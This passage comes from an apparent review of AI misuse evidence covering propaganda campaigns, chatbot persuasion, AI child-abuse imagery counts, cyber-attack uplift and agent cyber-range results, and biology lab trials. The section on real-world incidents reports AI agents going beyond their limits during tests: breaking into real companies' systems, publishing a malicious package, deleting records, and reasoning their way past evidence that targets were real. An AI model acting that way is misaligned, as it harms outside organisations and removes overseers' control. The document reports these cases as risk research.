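Distribution is usually the expensive step in propaganda. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, told LAist in 2024 that AI had increased the volume of propaganda and improved translations but had not solved the problem of getting it in front of people credibly. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from the research company Graphika, found that AI had made production faster and larger in scale. Researchers had expected it to make campaigns more sophisticated as well.

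Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 did reach an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how Russian and Iranian operators used ChatGPT until the company banned their accounts. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few had previously scored above 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Russian campaign scored 5 and the Iranian one 4.

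The Russian operators ran a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they also used it for fake leaked documents and the scripts of fake recordings. Much of what the centre published, however, was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

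Some of the fakes spread widely. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a fake recording of a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, and the government had to deny it. However, Bot Mutiny notes that the operators' internal reports overstate their success by taking credit for some events they did not cause.

The operators of the Iranian campaign used ChatGPT for both long articles and social media comments. They invented seven journalists, polished the articles with ChatGPT and sent them to editors. About a dozen small and medium outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated comments in batches, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2. The comments took less work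 to produce and achieved less, while the articles reached the existing audiences of real publications. Even so, the articles often drew little reaction from readers.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert campaigns in two and a half years, and those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. A 2026 OpenAI report describes a campaign, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The company found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully.

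OpenAI judged that the October campaigns resembled those of the years before AI, but "used AI to make some of the workflows easier". That seems right for what the company could observe, but its view is incomplete because, as its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges, operators may use several companies' models at different points in their work. Help with paperwork also matters, because time saved on reports and planning leaves staff more time to cultivate editors and recruit employees, which models do less well. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) describes Iranian state propagandists using Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

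### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

Reaching people is only useful to a propagandist if it changes what they think or do, and DiResta considers it an open question whether foreign campaigns achieve this. The evidence is clearer that conversations with chatbots can persuade people. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), on the *Lawfare* podcast *Scaling Laws*, discussed experiments by David Rand and others in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences between candidates.

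In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements typically do. The models mostly used factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong.

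*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added much less. This suggests that propagandists could get much of the gain in persuasiveness without a profile of each voter. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

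These experiments measure the formula's p with d close to zero, because the participants had agreed to take part and stayed for the conversation. A propagandist would first have to get millions of strangers to discuss politics with an unfamiliar chatbot, and fake social media comments do not achieve that. This obstacle would be much smaller for anyone who controls a chatbot that people already use.

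### When making the image is the attack

Fraud and propaganda fail if their targets ignore them, but a sexual image made without consent violates the person it shows simply by existing. An image of a child does harm even if it reaches only one person. Sharing such images takes no skill, so no difficult last stage protects the victim, and almost anything that makes the images easier to produce makes the whole attack easier. This reasoning fits Kapoor and colleagues' early verdict that open models add considerable risk here.

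The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, publishes the most detailed counts. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024.

That modest rise came with a large shift from still images to video. The foundation's analysts found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The number of still images must therefore have fallen, from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Analysts placed 2,230 of the videos, almost two thirds, in the most serious category under UK law. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) says the videos often show recognisable real children.

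AI-generated material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation handles. The charity confirmed 311,610 reports of child sexual abuse material in 2025, according to its annual report. Of these, 491 contained realistic AI-generated material, up from 193 the year before, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can cover many images, and the figures include only what analysts found and recognised, which may be a small fraction of what people made. As AI images become harder to tell from photographs, analysts may also record some of them as photographs.

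Some of the models that generate such images were trained on data that included images of real abuse. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit of LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images that developers had used to train image models. Thiel found 3,226 entries that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand. LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, withdrew it. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 suspect links, identified with help from the Internet Watch Foundation and other child protection groups.

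The cleanup stopped new developers from downloading those links from LAION, but it could not change the copies that others already held or the open-weight models already trained on them. A model trained on a clean data set can still be unsafe, because it can combine things it learned separately.

Lawmakers have targeted both abusive images and the AI tools used to make them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. In Britain, where realistic AI images of child abuse were already illegal, the government introduced a bill in 2025 to outlaw AI tools designed to make them. In *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation calls on the European Union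 to criminalise AI-generated child sexual abuse material in all its forms.

A removal rule limits how far an image spreads, but it takes effect only after the victim or someone else has found the image. A ban on tools acts earlier, when the image is made, which is where AI has reduced the cost. The ban is easier to enforce against a company that sells an app than against a person running a downloaded model at home.

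## Do models help people break into computer systems?

Breaking into a network takes a series of steps, and an attacker who gets stuck on one usually gains nothing. In controlled tests, people using 2025 chatbots rarely completed difficult practice attacks. By April 2026, AI agents could complete the same attacks with almost no human help, and by November they were breaking into a simulated network that specialists had built to be hard to enter.

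### What chatbots did for people in 2025

The best evidence about people comes from a randomized controlled trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to measure how much models help attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which studied 157 people, some novices and others with a technical background, between September 2025 and January 2026. They worked on three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack on a practice system. Half could use leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

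Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, so chance could account for them.

A trial of this size can easily miss a large effect. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 of them would have worked with AI and 39 without. If 38 percent finished with AI and 20 percent without it, the 95 percent interval for the 18-point difference would run from about −2 to +38 points, which is consistent with both no help and a near tripling of the success rate. The harder chains are more informative, because if a chatbot had made them easy, the difference would have been clear even in small groups.

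AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think the models gave people some mix of basic skill and motivation to continue, rather than simply speeding up every task. Getting started is a bottleneck for a novice who would otherwise give up in the first hour. On the harder chains, the bottleneck seems to have come later, when a chatbot's advice was no longer enough. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future studies focus on such bottlenecks, since a small gain there could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

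Novices who completed a challenge with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those who completed one without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The difference for novices was not statistically significant, but it may understate how much time AI would save an individual novice. The few novices who finish without AI are probably the most skilled, while AI may also help some slower novices finish, which would lower the AI group's average speed.

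Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured how much models with safeguards help people. An attacker using a model without safeguards would not have lost that time.

### From answers to actions

The models in the trial were already old when RAND published the results in May 2026. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, published a month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both publicly available in April. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model use for all the challenges together cost less than $20. People in the trial had been given eight hours. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security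 knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with frozen processes.

A chatbot's user has to understand the advice, carry it out, notice what went wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful correction. A novice can fail at any of these, and failure becomes more likely as the number of steps grows. An agent carries out the steps, checks the results and corrects mistakes itself. It would have run the birdwatcher's mapping program, found her sightings in the Indian Ocean and corrected the coordinates before she opened the map. She would only have had to install the agent and say what she wanted. Sperisen and colleagues think some people without technical skills may still find the installation daunting, but chatbots can help with that too.

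The follow-up used agents running on newer models than the chatbots in the trial, so it doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the models. An older experiment that Anthropic has described separates them better. Researchers gave six models ten simulated networks to attack. No model completed an attack from start to finish in any of the networks, but with a toolkit built for the purpose, models succeeded in nine of the ten. The tools around a model can therefore determine whether an attack succeeds, although by April 2026 an ordinary programming agent was enough for RAND's challenges.

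No novices took part in the follow-up, despite its title. Researchers ran the agents themselves and did not randomly assign people to work with or without them. In Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, RAND tested the person alone and the person with a chatbot in 2025, then the model alone in 2026. Applying the 2026 results to novices is an inference, though a fairly safe one for these challenges, because the instructions required no expertise and people in the earlier trial rarely solved the harder challenges.

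The results may slightly overstate the agents' abilities, because one model saved time and money by building on progress another model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding in its own right, because an organisation that only partly repairs the damage from one intrusion may make the next one cheaper.

Sperisen and colleagues also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. The evidence supports this for systems that nobody has updated or is watching. It is much weaker for networks with a working security team, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders.

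### How far agents had come by the end of 2026

Most of the recent evidence is about agents working alone, and much of it comes from AISI, which builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for agents to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two such ranges. Each doubling of the computing power a model could use brought roughly the same gain in performance, with no sign of a plateau.

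Test results depend on how much the testers spend. Until late 2025, spending more did little to improve results, because models got stuck early. AISI and the testing company Irregular have since found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A model that failed a low-budget test in 2026 might therefore well have passed with more money.

AISI also measures the length of security task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models then exceeded both trends. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all six of the longest tasks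 on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure its limit. The measure was already rough, because AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Models took a little longer to complete the ranges. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy.

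| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, weakly defended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, better secured | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, better secured | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
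| Zero Energy, better secured | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The builders deliberately left a way into the earlier ranges but not into this one, so the agents had to find a route that AISI had not planned, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes in twelve runs could be partly luck, but a model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would be unlikely to succeed every time.

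The time and money needed for a successful run also fell quickly. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The five-hour run in the headline was the fastest and cost about $50. Some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months that AISI had needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. It doesn't show how long a skilled person would have taken to pass the test, which is the relevant baseline.

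A configuration mistake also gave the agents more access to the internal systems than AISI had planned, roughly as if an earlier intruder had already gained a foothold. The testers had switched off one group of built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that this is very unlike most real organisations. A small network gives an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search, so it isn't obvious whether the small size made the attack easier or harder.

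These conditions may explain an apparent conflict with another test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was well secured compared with earlier ranges, but AISI does not claim that it was as secure as a target can be. AISI also regards its result as a lower bound, because a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might have taken the models further. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

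The models probably score so high partly because they remember old flaws from their training data. GPT-6 Astra's score on a security benchmark fell from 100 to 39 percent when the benchmark was rebuilt without historical flaws, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model. The lower score is some comfort to defenders whose systems are fully up to date, but the higher one is closer to what an organisation faces if it has left old flaws unrepaired. Attackers looking for an easy target will prefer such organisations.

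### Which of these models can an attacker get?

AISI tested the Astra models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on high-risk security help. Anyone can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so test results for those models are close to what an attacker could get from them.

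In July 2026 AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier hosted models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind hosted models, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

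DeepSeek V4-Pro is cheaper to run, but on The Last Ones it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model seven months older that was never among the strongest. It is fairer to compare costs only on shorter tasks that both models in a pair always solved. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. For work that an open-weight model can do reliably, the price had fallen by more than half in one case and by about 98 percent in the other.

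The next open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better on the long attack, The Last Ones. AISI and its American counterpart tested it for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average it reached step 17 of 32, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. The later steps are harder and take longer, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half of the work.

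Moonshot AI published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new model matches Anthropic's hosted model from June 2026 on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. The gap between open and hosted models therefore stayed about the same while both improved. If the gap holds, people could download a model with the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra sometime in 2027.

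### What an undefended network leaves out

Zero Energy had automatic security software, but nobody watched or responded to its alerts. The older ranges had no active defence. In such networks an agent can keep trying after each failure until its budget runs out. In a defended network, each failure may raise an alarm, after which somebody disconnects a machine or closes the account the intruder was using.

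Even a small chance of detection at each step greatly reduces the success rate of a long attack. Suppose an agent completes a 32-step attack in 60 percent of its attempts when there is no defender. If a defender has a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping it at each step, independently of the others, the agent has only a 19 percent chance of avoiding detection through all 32 steps (0.95³²), and its overall success rate falls to about 12 percent. With a 2 percent chance per step, the success rate would be about 31 percent. Agents may also be easier to detect than a careful human intruder, since they gain nothing in these tests by avoiding detection.

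Irregular's results suggest that models have improved less at evading detection than at other attack skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's individual exercises in simulated network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 94 percent of the network attack exercises and 85 percent of those on flaws. In exercises on evading detection, the two models scored 52 and 51 percent.

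How much a defender helps depends on the defender's detection tools. AISI let agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems that had the same detection tools as the real ones. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, while a more advanced monitoring system detected some of the aggressive behaviour. An organisation that relies on a basic product may be closer to the undefended test range than its managers believe.

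Very few figures exist for agents attacking a system while a defender responds. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0 and 55 percent, depending on the set-up, once an automated defender could respond during the attack. Alias Robotics sells such defences, so its figures need independent confirmation. The wide range is still believable, because a defender who reacts in seconds is a different obstacle from one who reads the alerts days later.

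Practice networks therefore overstate how often an agent would succeed against a particular well-run organisation. They are a better guide to the chances of an attacker who does not mind which organisation they break into and who, at a couple of hundred dollars per attempt, can afford many failures. Defenders also benefit from the same models, which may offset attackers' gains. Neither practice networks nor trials with volunteers can show how criminals and states use these models.

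### When the tests reached real systems

Several agents have accidentally broken into real organisations' systems during tests that should have been cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. In all four incidents, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left them online. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

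Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it had identified them as real. When Anthropic replayed that run from various points, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

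None of these organisations was a practice target, and the models got past whatever defences they had. This is the strongest evidence from testing that success on a practice range can carry over to real systems, but it does not give a success rate. There were seven such runs, and Anthropic found six of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. In most of the other runs, the model had no reason to leave the exercise, so those runs do not count as failed attacks. We also know only of organisations that the models broke into, so the seven runs can show that some real systems are vulnerable to these agents, but not how many.

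In these incidents, the models had plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real but tended to interpret it in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that explanation. When the researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

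In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models' outputs described the replication as simulated, which in that case was correct.

Other testers have had similar trouble. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI describes an AISI exercise that began in July, in which the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond that scope. Two involved GPT-5.6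 Sol and the rest involved models from another company.

An agent that ignores the limits of its task may help a criminal by continuing where a more cautious model would stop, but it may also attack the wrong company or draw attention to itself. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Someone running an open-weight model without safeguards would not have that barrier, and an inexperienced person might not notice that the agent had attacked the wrong target.

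## Do models help people do dangerous biology?

An AI agent can attack a computer network without hands-on human work, but most of the work in biology must still be done by hand, on living material that can fail for reasons nobody sees. Models now help beginners a great deal on written tests. The largest public laboratory trial, run in 2025, found that they helped far less, and researchers disagree about whether that result still holds and whether beginners are the right people to worry about.

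### Early studies of written plans

Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later ones. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest divided 36 people with varied experience into small teams and asked each to plan a fictional biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Specialists scored how feasible each plan was. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one chatbot scored slightly higher and teams with the other scored slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

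OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had some training in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and graders marked everyone's written answers out of 10. The biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

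Both studies were too small to detect a moderate effect. RAND had only one plan from each team to compare, and OpenAI had about 25 people in each of its four groups. The models were also weak by later standards. RAND's participants lost time to refusals, while OpenAI gave its biologists a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse. Neither study required participants to carry out what they had written.

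### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial in which people did the laboratory work instead of describing it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone in an equipped laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that together modelled reconstructing a virus, with safe substitutes for anything dangerous.

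The researchers told participants what result to achieve but not how to achieve it. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots and was then randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 76 people could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other group of 77 could use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

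| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the core task with the most successes | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) |
| Completed that same task, among regular attenders only | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |

Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance the outcome in the first row as their main one. Its P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about three times in four.

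However, a comparison of four people with five cannot reveal much. The team had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish, and based the size of the trial on those rates. At the low success rates that actually occurred, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. On its own, the main result is consistent with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

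Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in one statistical model, in an analysis they added afterwards. It suggests that having a chatbot makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that the chatbots helped at all was 85.5 percent. For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, even though fewer people in the chatbot group completed them. This is because the estimate also uses results from the other tasks, where that group mostly did better.

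The model group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages. For 21 of these, the share of people who reached the stage was higher in the model group. On the core task with the most successes, the model group finished about six days sooner. The pattern was similar in RAND's trial of computer attacks, with the clearest gains for novices at the start of a challenge. A person who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, but the biology trial ended too soon to show this.

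*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, provides even weaker evidence in the same direction. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would still occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates are hard to apply to a person working alone.

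### What forecasters had expected

Most specialists had expected the models to help more. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The respondents were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

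| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although they knew the work best. Their main mistake was to expect nearly a third of beginners to succeed without a model. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. But the virologists' median forecasts with and without a model imply an uplift ratio of 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.42, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between such small groups are uncertain.

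They also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result, their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Nearly half left their forecast unchanged and nine raised it. The forecasters evidently thought the trial was relevant to the risk but far from decisive.

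The forecasters also expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of the model group would finish if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11 percent in 2030. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25 percent finished with models and 5 percent without, they put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7 percent. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double their estimate of the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

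### Much larger gains on a computer

Models of the same generation gave novices far more help with questions they could answer at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of difficult questions and computing tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy worked through the written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did the longer computing tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours.

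The paper's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. This figure appears to be a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself was about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them, or roughly 3.4 times as high. That is still a large gain, and even the low end of the interval for the odds ratio, 2.63, is well above 1, the value that would mean no difference.

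The novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On one virology test, novices with models scored 27.7 percent, experts 22.2 percent, and novices without models 5.1 percent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, so the results are weak evidence of how novices would compare with experts if both had models.

Novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3 percent and models alone scored 49.2 percent, so Vaccaro and colleagues' synergy ratio was about 0.5. The clearest exception was a test on which the novices scored 27.8 percent and the best model 21.1 percent. But some participants had found that test's questions posted online in full, and Zhang and colleagues stopped using it early, so it is poor evidence that the novices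 improved on what the model could do alone.

These figures suggest that the measured uplift understates how much models would help someone who learned to trust them more. But more trust is also risky, because the novices had little idea when they were wrong. When they said they were completely certain, those with models were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for those without.

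One of the long tasks showed no gain from using models. Participants with models scored 53.4 percent and those without scored 58.2 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups had received the scientific paper on which the task was based, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for it. If so, much of the benefit in other tasks came from finding and sorting material. Some refusals and an omission in the instructions also affected this task, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

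Almost 90 percent of the people with access to models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards barely reduce dangerous use. The finding shows that the safeguards of mid-2025 let through a lot of advanced biology. It is weaker evidence that they would let through openly dangerous requests, because a student could reasonably have asked many of the test questions.

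### Why so little of this reached the laboratory

The usual explanation is hands-on skill. Experienced scientists have what researchers call tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, such as how a healthy sample should look. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if beginners need to watch someone do the work. During the study, the model group came to think the models were helping less, while the internet group grew more convinced that models would have helped them.

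Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that this explanation fails to separate basic manual techniques, which a novice can learn in weeks, from the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They work at SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, and they point to the thousands of students who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. But those students usually have teachers, and the trial's participants had none.

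The trial gives their argument some support. Its designers expected one core task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group completed it unaided. Few people completed the other two core tasks. One of those required people to work out a correct plan on a computer before any laboratory work began, and it was the only task that the model group completed at a lower rate than the internet group.

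In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND re-examined the conversations and notebooks of the 60 people in the model group who had begun that task. By their last attempt, only 29 were following a plan that could have worked. The original records had suggested that 56 chose suitable materials, so poor lab technique seemed to be the main reason only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had asked for a mixture of right and wrong materials.

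The success rate in the practical part could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41 percent, instead of 12 in 56, or 21 percent. Models frequently gave bad advice at this stage, and a beginner had no way to recognise it. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people with good plans may also have been more careful workers.

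The reanalysis changes what the trial implies about newer models, because better text can correct a bad plan even though it can do little for poor manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and are better at handling badly worded questions. Even so, most people with a workable plan failed, so correct advice would not have been enough for them.

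Poor questions were a separate problem. Experts write most benchmark questions and include technical terms and details that a beginner may leave out. In the model group, 40 percent of participants never gave a model a photograph of their work, although all of them could. But on the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed. Using models more in the same way may not help someone who doesn't know what to ask.

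Current agents have a related weakness in choosing which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents 20 sets of real laboratory records, each ending just before the scientists chose their next experiment, and asked the agents to make the choice. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. A different choice might sometimes have been just as good, so the scores may slightly understate the agents' ability.

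The agents interpreted past experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. A specialist can give that hint, but a beginner usually can't. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, similarly criticizes older benchmarks for relying on clean images chosen for scientific papers, when ordinary lab work produces failed experiments and ambiguous pictures.

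### What experts gain

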